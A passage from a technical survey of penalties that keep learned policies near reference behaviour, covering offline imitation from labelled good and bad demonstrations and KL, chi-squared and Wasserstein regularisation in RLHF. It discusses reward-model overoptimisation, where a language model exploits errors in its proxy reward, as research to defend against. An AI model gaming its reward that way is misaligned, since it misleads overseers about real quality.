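In the boat race, a designer who noticed the circling could mark those recordings as bad and train a new agent to avoid what they show. Records of failure often exist already. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) mentions black-box data from crashed cars and toxic replies that chatbot users report. The usual setting is offline imitation learning, where the agent has a fixed set of recorded trajectories without rewards and can't try anything out until training is over. People have marked a few trajectories as good or bad. The rest are unmarked and contain both kinds of behaviour.

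### Why repulsion is harder than attraction

The distributions of visits are μ for the agent, μ_G for the good trajectories and μ_B for the bad ones. Pulling the agent towards good visits is easy in principle, because it means minimising KL(μ‖μ_G), which is convex in μ. Zhang and colleagues used this divergence as a caution penalty. Pushing the agent away from bad visits means maximising KL(μ‖μ_B), which is also convex, so its maxima lie at corners of the set of possible distributions. If the bad runs spend half their time in each of two rooms, KL(μ‖μ_B) is log 2 whether the agent stays in the first room or the second, so training may end in either. An equal mixture of these two best policies has the same visit distribution as the bad runs.

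Jang and colleagues consider rewarding the agent for KL divergence from the bad runs and penalising it for KL divergence from the unmarked data. They reject the idea because a single visit to a recorded state that is absent from the bad runs would make the reward infinite. Abdullah and colleagues' repelling Wasserstein term stays finite if the feature space is bounded, but it can still drive the agent to the far end, as in the corridor with the cliff.

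Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *UNIQ*, trained agents only to move away from unsafe demonstrations, using an objective that is neither convex nor concave in the Q-values. They tested it on a task where a simulated robot presses buttons among hazards. In the easiest version, copying the unmarked data gave an average return of 26 at a safety cost of 93. UNIQ lowered the cost to 12, under the limit of 25, but the return fell to 9. A safe policy that had supplied some of the data had a return of 16 at a cost of 24, so a higher return was possible within the limit. Hoang and colleagues explain that avoiding the bad actions left the agent with no high-return options.

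### Reweighting the data

An offline agent has to stay fairly close to its data, since the data don't show what unrecorded actions would lead to. Stationary distribution correction estimation (DICE) methods keep it close by training it to copy recorded actions with different weights. Let μ_U be the distribution of visits in the data, and let μ be the occupancy measure the designer wants. A DICE method computes the density ratio w = μ/μ_U for each recorded state and action, and the agent copies each recorded action with weight w. An action with w = 3 counts as three examples, and one with w = 0 is ignored.

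Jang and colleagues trace this family of methods to DualDICE (2019), which used these ratios to evaluate one policy from another policy's data. AlgaeDICE and ValueDICE extended the idea to reinforcement learning and imitation, but they alternate between minimising and maximising, which can be unstable offline. Later methods such as DemoDICE solve for the ratios directly. *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu) uses the approach to infer constraints from demonstrations.

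### A difference of two divergences

Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, combined attraction and repulsion in a DICE method called ContraDICE. It minimises KL(μ‖μ_G) − α KL(μ‖μ_B), where α sets the strength of the repulsion. For α up to 1, this objective is convex:

KL(μ‖μ_G) − α KL(μ‖μ_B)

= Σ μ log μ − Σ μ log μ_G − α Σ μ log μ + α Σ μ log μ_B

= (1 − α) Σ μ log μ + Σ μ (α log μ_B − log μ_G)

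The first sum is convex because t log t is convex, and its weight 1 − α is nonnegative when α ≤ 1. The second sum is linear in μ. (The published proof omits the logarithms from the linear term, but this doesn't affect the argument.) At α = 1 only the linear part remains, and the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward log(μ_G/μ_B). When α > 1, the first term becomes concave and the solutions again lie at corners of the feasible set.

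The proof relies on an unusual property of KL, that its second derivative with respect to μ(s) is 1/μ(s) whatever the reference distribution. Subtracting α times one KL from another therefore leaves a second derivative of (1 − α)/μ(s). For chi-squared, the second derivative is 2/μ_G(s) or 2/μ_B(s), and the difference 2/μ_G(s) − 2α/μ_B(s) is negative at any state that good runs visit more than 1/α times as often as bad runs. With α = 0.5, convexity is no longer guaranteed if good runs visit even one state more than twice as often as bad runs, and the designer hopes to find such states.

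Rewards can be infinite even when the objective is convex. If good runs enter a state that bad runs never enter, α log μ_B is minus infinity in that state, and a single visit gives the policy the best possible objective value. ContraDICE avoids this in practice because it estimates the ratios with classifiers, whose outputs stay finite. The size of the bonus then depends on how confident the classifier is.

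Hoang and colleagues next take μ_U to be the good and unmarked data together and insert it into both logarithms. The problem becomes

maximise Σ μ Ψ − (1 − α) KL(μ‖μ_U), where Ψ = log(μ_G/μ_U) − α log(μ_B/μ_U)

This is the usual penalised objective, with Ψ as the reward, the recorded data as the reference distribution and a penalty weight of λ = 1 − α. Stronger repulsion therefore also weakens the penalty for departing from the data.

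### Where good and bad runs overlap

Suppose a robot's recordings cover a corridor, a ramp and a stairwell. Good and bad runs both spend 80% of their time in the corridor, and 10% of the data comes from good runs. For the last column, we assume the robot can divide its time freely, so the best μ is proportional to μ_G · (μ_G/μ_B)^(α/(1 − α)).

| Place | Good runs | Bad runs | All data | Ψ at α = 0 | Ψ at α = 0.5 | Best share at α = 0.5 |
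|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 | 18% |
| Ramp | 19% | 1% | 2.8% | 1.9 | 2.4 | 82% |
| Stairwell | 1% | 19% | 17.2% | −2.8 | −2.9 | 0.01% |

In the corridor the log-ratio reward is zero at both settings, so the robot can learn which way to turn only from the rewards on the ramp and in the stairwell.

A reward of zero can still discourage a behaviour, however, if another earns more. The reward on the ramp is 2.4, so the best agent spends only 18% of its time in the corridor, compared with 80% in the good runs. At α = 0.8, the agent's time in the corridor is 0.003%. In a real building, the balance equation limits this effect. Repulsion reduces time in the stairwell from 1% to 0.01%, but it also discourages harmless behaviour that good and bad runs share. The reward can even turn negative for harmless behaviour that is more common in bad runs, as motorway driving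 might be among reckless drivers.

### From visits to Q-values

To train on recorded steps, Hoang and colleagues give each state-action pair a price for breaking the balance equation. These prices behave like Q-values, and for any given prices the best μ has a formula. The remaining objective contains the average over the data of

exp([Ψ(s, a) + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)] / (1 − α))

Training on this objective directly would be adversarial, because the policy maximises it while Q minimises it. The exponential can also become very large. Hoang and colleagues therefore add a term that keeps the policy near the recorded actions, and replace the exponential eᵗ with its tangent line 1 + t, which never exceeds it. The best policy for any Q then also has an explicit formula, and substituting that formula into the objective leaves a single convex minimisation over Q.

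The tangent line has a cost. Adding a constant c to every Q-value changes the simplified objective by (1 − γ)c(1 − A), where A is the average of exp(Ψ/(1 − α)) over the data. In the robot example A is 4.4, so the objective falls without limit as c grows, and no best Q exists. Hoang and colleagues also add half the square of Q(s, a) − γV(s′), where V is the value of the next state. They present this term as an aid to stability, but here it is what makes a solution possible. With V held fixed, the update moves Q(s, a) towards

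exp(Ψ(s, a)/(1 − α)) + γV(s′)

In practice, the algorithm is therefore Q-learning with a reward of exp(Ψ/(1 − α)). At α = 0.5, the reward is 1 in the corridor, 129 on the ramp and 0.003 in the stairwell. Compared with a step in the corridor, a step in the stairwell earns about 1 less and a step on the ramp earns 128 more, so the reward guides the robot more by attracting it to the ramp than by deterring it from the stairwell. Like GAIL's reward, it favours longer episodes. It also magnifies errors in the estimated ratio μ_G/μ_U. If a classifier's estimate is twice the true value, the reward is four times too high at α = 0.5 and 32 times too high at α = 0.8.

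### What ContraDICE achieved

Hoang and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated tasks involving walking robots, a robot hand and a kitchen, with two datasets for each task. One expert trajectory served as the good data, and 10 or 25 poor ones as the bad data. The unmarked data combined a whole collection of poor or mediocre trajectories with expert ones, usually 30 or 100. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches a benchmark expert.

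| Method | Marked data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ContraDICE | Good and bad | 94.1 |
| ContraDICE without repulsion | Good | 78.8 |
| ReCOIL | Good | 56.6 |
| ILID | Good | 32.4 |
| Copying the unmarked data | None | 26.4 |
| SMODICE | Good | 21.2 |
| SafeDICE | Bad | 19.5 |
| DWBC, adapted | Good and bad | 9.2 |
| Copying the good trajectory | Good | 2.9 |

The comparison between the first two rows is the most informative because they differ only in the bad data. The largest gain, from 34.5 to 92.1, came on a task where the hand moves a ball. The method needed three to five good trajectories to reach its best performance without bad data, but only one when it also had ten bad trajectories.

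The experiments measure task reward rather than safety, and the bad trajectories mostly came from unskilled agents or imperfect demonstrations. The results therefore show that labelled failures help an agent find the skilled runs in a mixed dataset. For each task and dataset, Hoang and colleagues chose a value of α between 0.2 and 0.8 and a value of β, which controls how strongly the policy favours high Q-values. On one hopping task the score was 4.7 with β = 1 and 94.4 with β = 30. Choosing these values normally requires running the policies, which offline learning doesn't allow.

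### Subtracting the bad runs

SafeDICE uses no good demonstrations and no repulsion. Jang and colleagues assume that the unmarked data are a mixture of one safe policy's visits, μ_P, and the visits of the policy behind the bad runs. If the bad share is m and μ_U now covers only unmarked data, then

μ_U = (1 − m) μ_P + m μ_B, so μ_P = (μ_U − m μ_B)/(1 − m)

The agent imitates μ_P by minimising a KL divergence, which is a convex problem. Because m is unknown, Jang and colleagues use the largest value that keeps μ_P from being negative anywhere, which is the smallest value of μ_U/μ_B in the data.

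In the robot example this ratio is 1 in the corridor, 2.8 on the ramp and 0.905 in the stairwell. The estimate of m is therefore 0.905, against a true value of 0.9, and the recovered policy spends 80% of its time in the corridor, 20% on the ramp and none in the stairwell. Subtraction thus handles the overlap better than repulsion did, since the corridor keeps its full share. If the smallest ratio of safe to bad visits is ε, the total variation between the true and recovered distributions is at most ε/(1 − ε). (The paper gives ε/(1 + ε) because of a sign error.)

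But a single bad estimate can spoil the result. If the classifier wrongly estimated the ratio as 0.5 for one recorded step, m would be 0.5 and the policy meant to be safe would spend 15% of its time in the stairwell.

Jang and colleagues measured the average safety cost, the share of runs that exceeded a cost limit, and the average cost of the worst tenth of runs. The table compares SafeDICE with plain copying and with COptiDICE, which is given the true reward and cost of every step.

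| Task | Method | Average cost | Runs over limit | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Copying | 184 | 48% | 393 |
| | SafeDICE | 155 | 34% | 404 |
| | COptiDICE | 98 | 6% | 184 |
| Walker | Copying | 152 | 22% | 531 |
| | SafeDICE | 69 | 0% | 125 |
| | COptiDICE | 78 | 1% | 160 |
| Quadruped | Copying | 178 | 38% | 328 |
| | SafeDICE | 148 | 24% | 309 |
| | COptiDICE | 130 | 16% | 263 |

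The walker result is impressive for ten marked runs, and SafeDICE kept almost all of the return on every task. But the data suited the method because they came from one safe and one unsafe policy. SafeDICE did worse in the UNIQ experiments, which also mixed two policies but used up to sixteen unsafe runs for each safe one. In the hardest task, its average cost was 233, compared with 224 for plain copying and a limit of 50. This may be because the method divides by 1 − m. With sixteen unsafe runs per safe one, 1 − m is about 0.06, so small errors in the ratios grow about seventeenfold.

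### Learning a cost from the bad runs

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) object in *OSIL* that real runs seldom divide into two kinds. They assume instead, as they do in *SafeMIL*, that the unmarked runs earn high rewards but can have any safety cost. OSIL trains a network to give each step a cost between 0 and 1, so that short stretches of marked runs have a higher total cost than stretches of unmarked ones. Another training term encourages the network to represent steps from the same stretch similarly. The policy then learns to copy the actions in the unmarked runs, with a penalty for predicted long-run cost.

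The copying term is an action penalty, so it has the weakness shown in the stairwell example, and the learned cost has to compensate. Burnwal and colleagues prove a bound on lost reward that depends on the largest KL divergence between action distributions in any state, but they train on the average divergence over recorded states. In a rarely recorded state, the policy can therefore take an action that is rare in the data much more often while barely worsening the objective.

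Some unmarked runs are as dangerous as the marked ones, so the cost network learns from some false comparisons. This matters little when marked runs have much higher costs than unmarked runs. On the walking task, marked runs had an average cost of 616 and unmarked runs 125. On a swimming task, the averages were closer, at 155 and 110. The learned cost recovered the true total cost of a run on three of six tasks, and only partly on the other three, including swimming.

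Burnwal and colleagues report that OSIL was nearly 2.8 times safer than the best alternative, averaged over the six tasks, while SafeDICE did about as well as plain copying on most of them. The 2.8 can overstate the difference in cost because their scale puts 0 at the cost of an agent trained on the true rewards and costs, and 1 at the maximum cost. If those two points were 20 and 120, agents with costs of 30 and 48 would score 0.1 and 0.28, a ratio of 2.8, although one cost is only 1.6 times the other. OSIL's costs came close to those of the fully informed agent, which is the more useful result. Burnwal and colleagues also report the worst fifth of runs on the same scale.

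### Unmarked failures and wrong marks

Bad demonstrations show only the failures that somebody recognised. Suppose 1% of the robot's unmarked data comes from a boiler room, taken from the corridor's share, and nobody has noticed that the room is dangerous. No marked run enters it, so SafeDICE attributes the whole 1% to the safe policy, and dividing by 1 − m raises this to 10.6% of the agent's target. Pure repulsion would favour the boiler room for the same reason.

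With ContraDICE, the good runs provide some protection. If the classifiers estimate both μ_G/μ_U and μ_B/μ_U at 0.01 in the boiler room, the training reward there is 0.01 for every α below 1. The repulsion has no effect, and the robot stays away only because the good runs avoided the room. For the same reason, the robot also avoids any harmless room that a single good trajectory missed.

Burnwal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may not learn to avoid behaviour missing from the marked runs. On one navigation task, performance declined gradually as they cut the marked set from 50 runs to 5. On two tasks they also tried a marked set in which dangerous runs were scarce and the rest were merely unsuccessful, and none of the methods learned a safe policy.

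Labelling mistakes do the most damage in the good set. ContraDICE's main experiments use one good trajectory, so mislabelling it would attract the agent to entirely the wrong behaviour. Bad sets tolerate more mistakes. If 5% of the robot's marked runs were really safe, SafeDICE would still recover the same policy from exact ratios, but 1 − m would fall from 0.095 to 0.05 and errors in the ratios would matter about twice as much. At 10%, the marked runs would be indistinguishable from the unmarked data. OSIL still beat the other methods on one navigation task when 20% of its marked set consisted of ordinary unmarked runs, and its performance declined as that share rose to 50%.

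## Penalties that keep a language model near its reference model

People also mark good and bad behaviour when they train chatbots, usually by choosing the better of two replies. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a large body of text and then on examples of good replies, which produces the reference model. Next, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which of two replies people would prefer. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

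The reward model is a proxy for human judgement, and training can exploit its mistakes. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2023), who used a stronger reward model to stand in for true quality. As the language model moved away from its starting point, the score it was trained on kept rising, while the stronger model's score rose at first and then fell.

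The usual safeguard is a KL penalty for leaving the reference model. For a prompt x and a reply y with tokens y₁ to y_N, training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − λ Σₙ log [π(yₙ | x, earlier tokens) / π_ref(yₙ | x, earlier tokens)]

Here r is the reward model's score and λ is the penalty weight. Laidlaw and colleagues call this penalty the industry standard, and Na, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, say most previous work uses it. Wang and colleagues, however, propose a method with no KL term in its objective, and use KL only to measure how far the model has drifted.

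### One reply and many turns

The KL penalty compares token choices, but for a single reply it is also an occupancy penalty. Its per-token terms add up to the log-ratio for the whole reply, so the earlier KL bound on expected harm applies to complete replies.

Other divergences don't add up this way. If every token has a chi-squared divergence of 0.1 whatever came before it, the sum over 200 tokens is 20, but the chi-squared divergence between whole replies is 1.1²⁰⁰ − 1, or about 190 million. Penalizing the sum over tokens is therefore a very different safeguard from penalizing the divergence between whole replies.

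Laidlaw and colleagues expect action and occupancy penalties to start to differ as language models hold long conversations and use tools. An agent's harm often occurs outside the transcript, in files or bank accounts, and many different transcripts can leave those in the same condition. Random tool results don't cause the difference, at least for KL. Both models would get the same results with the same probabilities, so those probabilities cancel in the ratio and the token terms still add up to the KL divergence between whole transcripts.

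Suppose an agent works for 1,000 steps, and at each step the reference model has a 0.01% chance of deleting an important file. Training raises this to 0.1%. The chance of at least one deletion rises from 10% to 63%, and the KL penalty, summed over all steps, is 1.4 before multiplying by λ. Training doesn't change how a second agent treats files, but it raises how often the agent starts its notes with "Next" instead of "Then" from 50% to 52.6%. The summed penalty is also 1.4. An occupancy penalty on the final state of the files would be 0.87 for the first agent and zero for the second.

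The summed KL penalty always reflects the deletions, because the divergence between transcripts is never smaller than the divergence between the states they lead to. But a weight large enough to prevent the deletions would also suppress thousands of harmless changes in wording. Averaging the penalty over steps instead would reduce it to 0.0014 for both agents and recreate the problem of the robot beside the stairwell.

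### When the reward model makes rare, enormous mistakes

Even for a single reply, a KL penalty can fail if the reward model occasionally overrates a reply by a huge amount. Let w be the ratio of the trained model's probability for a reply to the reference model's. At the optimum, no reply can offer a better net reward than another, so r − λ log w has to be the same for all of them. Hence w is proportional to exp(r/λ). With a chi-squared penalty on whole replies, the same argument gives

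w = 1 + (r − r̄)/(2λ)

wherever this is positive, where r̄ is the reference model's average score. A reply's probability therefore grows exponentially with its score under KL, but only linearly under chi-squared.

Suppose each score is the reply's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Training with a KL penalty at λ = 1 then raises the average quality by 1 and the average error by 1, so half of the gain in score is a real improvement in the replies.

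Now suppose the error has a heavy tail, exceeding x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1. Its variance is only 0.75. A model could behave like the reference 99% of the time and otherwise give replies with extreme errors. The table shows two such models.

| Errors in the other 1% of replies | Share under the reference | Gain in score | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 15 | 0.15 | 10⁵ |
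| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 15,000 | 0.36 | 10¹⁴ |

The gain grows a thousandfold while KL little more than doubles. However large the KL weight λ is, there is a threshold beyond which the gain outweighs the penalty, and true quality would not improve because it is independent of the error. Under a chi-squared penalty with λ = 1, the penalty far outweighs the gain for both models, and the best model improves quality by roughly half a standard deviation. The chi-squared penalty requires only that the error have finite variance, whereas the KL penalty requires the average of exp(r/λ) to be finite. Neither penalty would work if the error had infinite variance.

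Real reward models can't have an infinite tail, because a limit on reply length leaves only finitely many possible replies. Designers can also cap the score. Reinforcement learning has to sample a reply before it can reinforce it, so training can't reach a reply with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ unless more common replies that also score well lead towards it.

But finite errors in the reward can still be large enough to outweigh the penalty. In the summarisation task of Na and colleagues, the best KL weight was 0.005. At that weight, one extra point of score offsets 200 units of log-ratio, so a reply could become e²⁰⁰ times as likely before the penalty cancelled the extra point. Reward models have no standard unit, so one point may be a lot or a little. Still, a penalty this small probably isn't the only thing keeping the model near its reference. Na and colleagues also trained for only one pass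 through the data, which may have limited how far the model moved.

### Chi-squared in practice

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two divergences on a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. They used a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one as a stand-in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds. The reference model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16.

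| Penalty weight | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 9.20 | 8.80 |
| 0.00025 | 14.05 | 9.48 |
| 0.0008 | 16.94 | 8.84 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 | 14.22 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 | 12.73 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 | 16.81 |
| 0.08 | 16.43 | 16.52 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 | 16.33 |
| 0.8 | 16.13 | 16.25 |

The best scores, 16.94 and 16.81, are too close to say much about which penalty is better, since the KL runs at that weight had a standard deviation of 0.27. The range of workable weights is more informative. Models trained with the chi-squared penalty beat the reference model at weights spanning a factor of 100, while those trained with KL did so only at two neighbouring weights, about a factor of three apart. A designer who can't see the true reward is therefore much more likely to choose a workable weight with chi-squared.

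Chi-squared was also more reliable. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, replies from the chi-squared runs beat the reference model's replies between 52% and 54% of the time. The KL runs had a median win rate of 51.5%, but one won only 12% of comparisons because it had learned to exploit the proxy.

However, the experiment seems not to have tested the usual KL penalty, KL(μ‖ν), which penalises a model for giving replies that the reference hardly ever gives. Laidlaw and colleagues added λ(log w + 1/w − 1) directly to the training loss for each sampled reply. The average of this term is the KL divergence, as they intended, but training follows the term's slope rather than its value. With the sampled replies held fixed, the slope is that of KL(ν‖μ), which penalises a model for neglecting the reference's replies. Their chi-squared formula, λ(w + 1/w − 2), has the slope of half the chi-squared divergence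 plus KL(ν‖μ). The table shows how strongly each version pushes down a reply that the model overuses, relative to one it uses as often as the reference does.

| Reply's density ratio w | Usual KL | KL as trained | Chi-squared as trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.999 | 1,000 |

The push from the KL penalty, as used in training, never exceeds 1, however much the model overuses a reply. The results are good evidence that a penalty should keep growing as the density ratio rises. They are weaker evidence about the penalty that most developers apply, which grows slowly but without limit.

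Mainly theoretical work by Huang and colleagues (2024), which Laidlaw and colleagues cite, also supports chi-squared. It proposes replacing KL with chi-squared in a method that learns directly from pairs of replies, without reinforcement learning. It concerns learning from preferences, whereas the correlated-proxy theorem covers any reward that correlates with the intended one.

### Charging less for synonyms

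Na and colleagues have nearly the opposite complaint about KL: that it is too harsh on harmless changes. Suppose the reference model, asked what is in a picture, answers "cat" with probability 90%, "kitten" with 5% and "table" with 5%. One trained model moves 40 percentage points from "cat" to "kitten", and another moves them from "cat" to "table". KL is 0.69 for both, because f-divergences ignore what the tokens mean. If "cat" is 0.2 from "kitten" and 1 from "table", the Wasserstein distance is 0.08 for the first model and 0.4 for the second. (In their own version of the example, KL is infinite, but that can't happen with an ordinary language model, which gives every token some probability.)

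Their method, Wasserstein policy regularisation, takes the ground cost from the reference model. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding, and the cost of moving probability between two tokens is the Euclidean distance between their embeddings. The embeddings stay fixed during training.

At each position in a reply, the method computes a smoothed Wasserstein distance between the two models' distributions over the next token. As with the trajectory features, this distance is a maximum over two test functions, here u for the trained model's tokens and v for the reference model's. The amount of smoothing, ρ, is 0.01. By the derivative recipe, u supplies the penalty, so choosing token yₙ costs λu(yₙ). (The published formula for u has the wrong sign. The penalties in the experiments rose with the KL penalty, so the code is presumably right.)

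The recipe works for a single token but not fully for a whole reply. Na and colleagues treat everything in the distance except the average of u as a constant that training can ignore. However, adding 1 to every u at a position and subtracting 1 from every v there raises the penalty at that position by λ without changing the distance. Earlier tokens help determine which positions the model reaches, so part of their penalty is arbitrary. Adding the reference's average of v to each token's penalty would remove that part.

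A full table of distances between all pairs of tokens would be too large to store, so Na and colleagues keep only the distances from each token to its 512 nearest neighbours and treat all others as infinite. At each position they also keep only the 128 most likely tokens from each model, plus the token actually chosen, and merge the rest into one dummy token. This leaves at most 258 tokens per position.

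The penalty can grade differences between near-synonyms but not between distant words. "Table" may well be outside the nearest 512 neighbours of "cat", in which case the cost between them is infinite, just as it is between "cat" and a random punctuation mark. If a likely token has no neighbours among the tokens to which the reference model gives high probability, there may be no valid transport plan, and the penalty then depends on the small constants that keep the calculation stable.

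### The win rates

Na and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and to reply in conversations. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared pairs of outputs, judging summaries on relevance, coherence, consistency and fluency, and conversational replies only on helpfulness. The table shows how often each method won.

| Penalty | Summaries against reference model | Summaries against KL | Dialogue against reference model | Dialogue against KL |
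|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(μ‖ν) | 85% | n/a | 83% | n/a |
| KL(ν‖μ) | 32% | 4% | 81% | 56% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 54% | 20% | 74% | 42% |
| Alpha-divergence (α = 0.5) | 72% | 30% | 79% | 52% |
| Total variation | 36% | 5% | 75% | 38% |
| Chi-squared | 90% | 54% | 80% | 34% |
| Wasserstein | 92% | 61% | 85% | 62% |

The Wasserstein penalty beat KL on both tasks by a moderate margin. Each figure comes from five samples of 50 prompts, which accounts for variation between prompts but not between training runs. On summaries with a seven-billion-parameter version of Gemma, the win rate against KL was only 53%. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks scored by GPT-4, the Wasserstein model scored 4.27, barely above the alpha-divergence model's 4.26, and KL came last with 4.00.

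The comparison with the other f-divergences looks unfair. Na and colleagues give each token a penalty of f(w)/w, where w is its density ratio. The average of this penalty is the divergence, but differentiating the divergence gives a per-token penalty of f′(w). These differ only by a constant for KL, but not for the other divergences. If the model uses one token twice as often as the reference and another half as often, a correct penalty is larger for the overused token. With f(w)/w, the two tokens get the same penalty under chi-squared, and the underused token gets the larger one under KL(ν‖μ), Jensen-Shannon, total variation and the alpha-divergence. If the training program treats these penalties as fixed rewards, as proximal policy optimisation normally does, the last four can push the model away from the reference.

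On summaries, the four reversed penalties did much worse than KL and chi-squared. Na and colleagues attribute the worst of these scores to exploding probability ratios, but the reversal explains them at least as well. The pattern doesn't hold for dialogue, where two of the four won more than half of their comparisons with KL, while chi-squared won only 34%. The Wasserstein penalty uses the correct derivative at each position, so KL is the only penalty in the table that it can be fairly compared with.

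### Reply quality or safety

None of these tests measures safety. The conversation data come from a collection of human preferences about both helpfulness and harmlessness, but the judge was asked only which reply was more helpful, so a clear answer to a dangerous request could win. In one published example, the Wasserstein-trained model's reply is plainly better than the KL-trained model's but no safer. The user wants a letter to a birth mother, and the Wasserstein-trained model writes it, while the KL-trained model gives advice about writing one.

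A safety test would measure whether the penalty stops the model from exploiting its reward model, for instance by continuing training and checking the replies with a stronger judge, as Gao and colleagues did. Na and colleagues compared the two penalties during training, each multiplied by its best weight. The penalties had a correlation of 0.92, but the Wasserstein penalty tended to be more lenient, which gives some reason for concern.

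Leniency towards synonyms is harmless only if nearby tokens are equally safe. Embeddings tend to place words close together when they appear in similar contexts, and these can include opposites such as "always" and "never", or two different doses of a drug. A model that changes "never mix these cleaning products" to "always" might therefore incur only a small penalty. The cliff in cell 1 illustrates the same problem, since the Wasserstein guarantee is useful only if harm changes gradually with the ground cost. Na and colleagues found that cosine distance, which compares the directions of embeddings, did slightly better than Euclidean distance, but it doesn't solve the problem of opposites.

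The token-level Wasserstein penalty, a sum of distances between next-token distributions, also doesn't limit how much whole replies differ, because one early substitution that adds little to the penalty can change everything that follows. The token-level KL terms, by contrast, add up to the KL divergence between whole replies.

### Hedging over rewards

Optimal transport can also protect against a bad reward model without penalising the language model. Wang and colleagues put a Wasserstein ball around the learned reward and guard against the worst reward inside it that could be the true one. The distance is between possible rewards, much as it was between possible transitions in the robust methods for changed environments.

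The ball's centre is a single learned reward function, so only one transport plan leads to it from any other distribution, as in the experiment with the hills. Wang and colleagues prove that, for each prompt, the ball reduces to a limit δ on the distance between the learned scores and the average true scores of all possible replies. Their algorithm measures this distance as the sum of the absolute differences.

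A cautious designer might choose the policy with the best worst-case reward. Wang and colleagues argue that this is too pessimistic and minimise the worst-case regret instead. Regret is the gap between the policy's reward and the reward of the best policy for the same true scores. If π gives reply i the probability πᵢ and the learned scores are rᵢ, the worst-case regret is

δ + maxᵢ (rᵢ − δπᵢ) − Σ πᵢ rᵢ

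In the worst case, the whole budget δ goes to one high-scoring reply that the policy rarely gives, making that reply's true reward higher than the reward model's estimate.

Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, with learned scores of 3, 2 and 0, and δ = 2. The table compares three policies by their average true reward.

| Policy | Shares of the three replies | Scores correct | First reply overrated by 2 | First reply underrated by 2 |
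|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the scores | 100%, 0%, 0% | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Best worst-case reward | 50%, 50%, 0% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 75%, 25%, 0% | 2.75 | 1.25 | 4.25 |

The second policy does not use the first reply's higher score. The third hedges but still favours the first reply. Its maximum regret is 0.75, compared with 1 for the first policy and 1.5 for the second.

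A language model has too many possible replies to list, so the practical algorithm works with sampled ones. It builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each reply against others to the same prompt. To this it adds a bonus for replies with high scores and low probabilities. In tests that treated a separate reward model as the measure of true quality, the best version peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO, 1.20 for proximal policy optimisation and 0.79 for the method based on worst-case reward. These are the highest scores during training, and a designer who couldn't measure true quality would not know when to stop training to get them.

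Zhu and colleagues describe a related approach that puts the ball around the preference data rather than the learned reward. Xu and colleagues (2025) and Sahu and Wells (2025) train a model for the worst shift in preferences within such a ball, in case its users want different things from the people who rated its replies.

A larger weight on a distance penalty moves the model back towards its reference, whose behaviour people have already seen. Hedging more over rewards, by raising the budget δ, instead moves the best policy towards giving every possible reply the same probability, which for a language model means random text. Wang and colleagues therefore have to keep δ from growing too large, and one of their rules does this by tracking the KL divergence from the reference model.

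## What the distances cost to compute

Na and colleagues cut each transport problem to at most 258 tokens, and Shahrooei and Baheri solved for a new transport plan only once per episode. Most of the penalties in the earlier cases involve similar approximations. The quality of the approximation can matter as much as the choice of distance, because the agent trains only against the estimate.

### Formulas, networks and linear programmes

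The action KL penalty takes the least computation. With a finite set of actions, a program sums π log(π/π_base) over the actions, using probabilities that both policies have to compute anyway. If two policies instead draw a steering angle from normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means m apart, the KL is m²/(2σ²). A 2-degree difference in means then gives a KL of 2 when σ is 1 degree and 200 when σ is 0.1 degrees. These formulas need the base policy's probabilities, so if only recordings of that policy exist, the designer has to train a copy of it first.

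Distributions of visited states have no such formula. Estimating an f-divergence between them requires training a discriminator, and estimating W₁ requires training a critic with limited slope. Suppose a state consists of 20 numbers and either network has two hidden layers of 256 units. The network then has about 71,000 weights, and one update on 256 states takes roughly 54 million multiplications. Its size doesn't grow with the number of recorded states.

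Exact solvers work directly on the transport plan, which has one entry for every pair of states. A 15 × 15 grid has 225 cells, so its plan has 50,625 entries. A plan for 10,000 sampled states has 100 million entries and takes up about 400 megabytes in 32-bit numbers. Training may need a new plan at every update.

Finding the best plan is a linear programme, since the cost and the required row and column totals are all linear in the plan's entries. *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026) recommends solving it with variants of shortest-path algorithms and the network simplex. *A Study of Performance of Optimal Transport* (2020) notes that the network simplex searches only among trees, which are sets of routes that connect all sources and targets without forming a loop. At each step, the algorithm adds a route that would lower the cost, shifts mass around the resulting loop until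 another route is empty, and drops that route. A tree on the grid has 449 routes, so at least 50,176 of the plan's entries are zero.

Zhu and colleagues give the running time for N points as proportional to N³ log N. By that formula, a solver that took ten milliseconds on the grid would take about 25 minutes on 10,000 states.

### Sinkhorn's algorithm

Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, called exact transport prohibitive beyond a few hundred bins and proposed solving the smoothed problem instead, which was several orders of magnitude faster. This is the smoothed distance that Abdullah and colleagues used, with a charge of strength ρ for plans that differ from random pairing. The algorithm is short:

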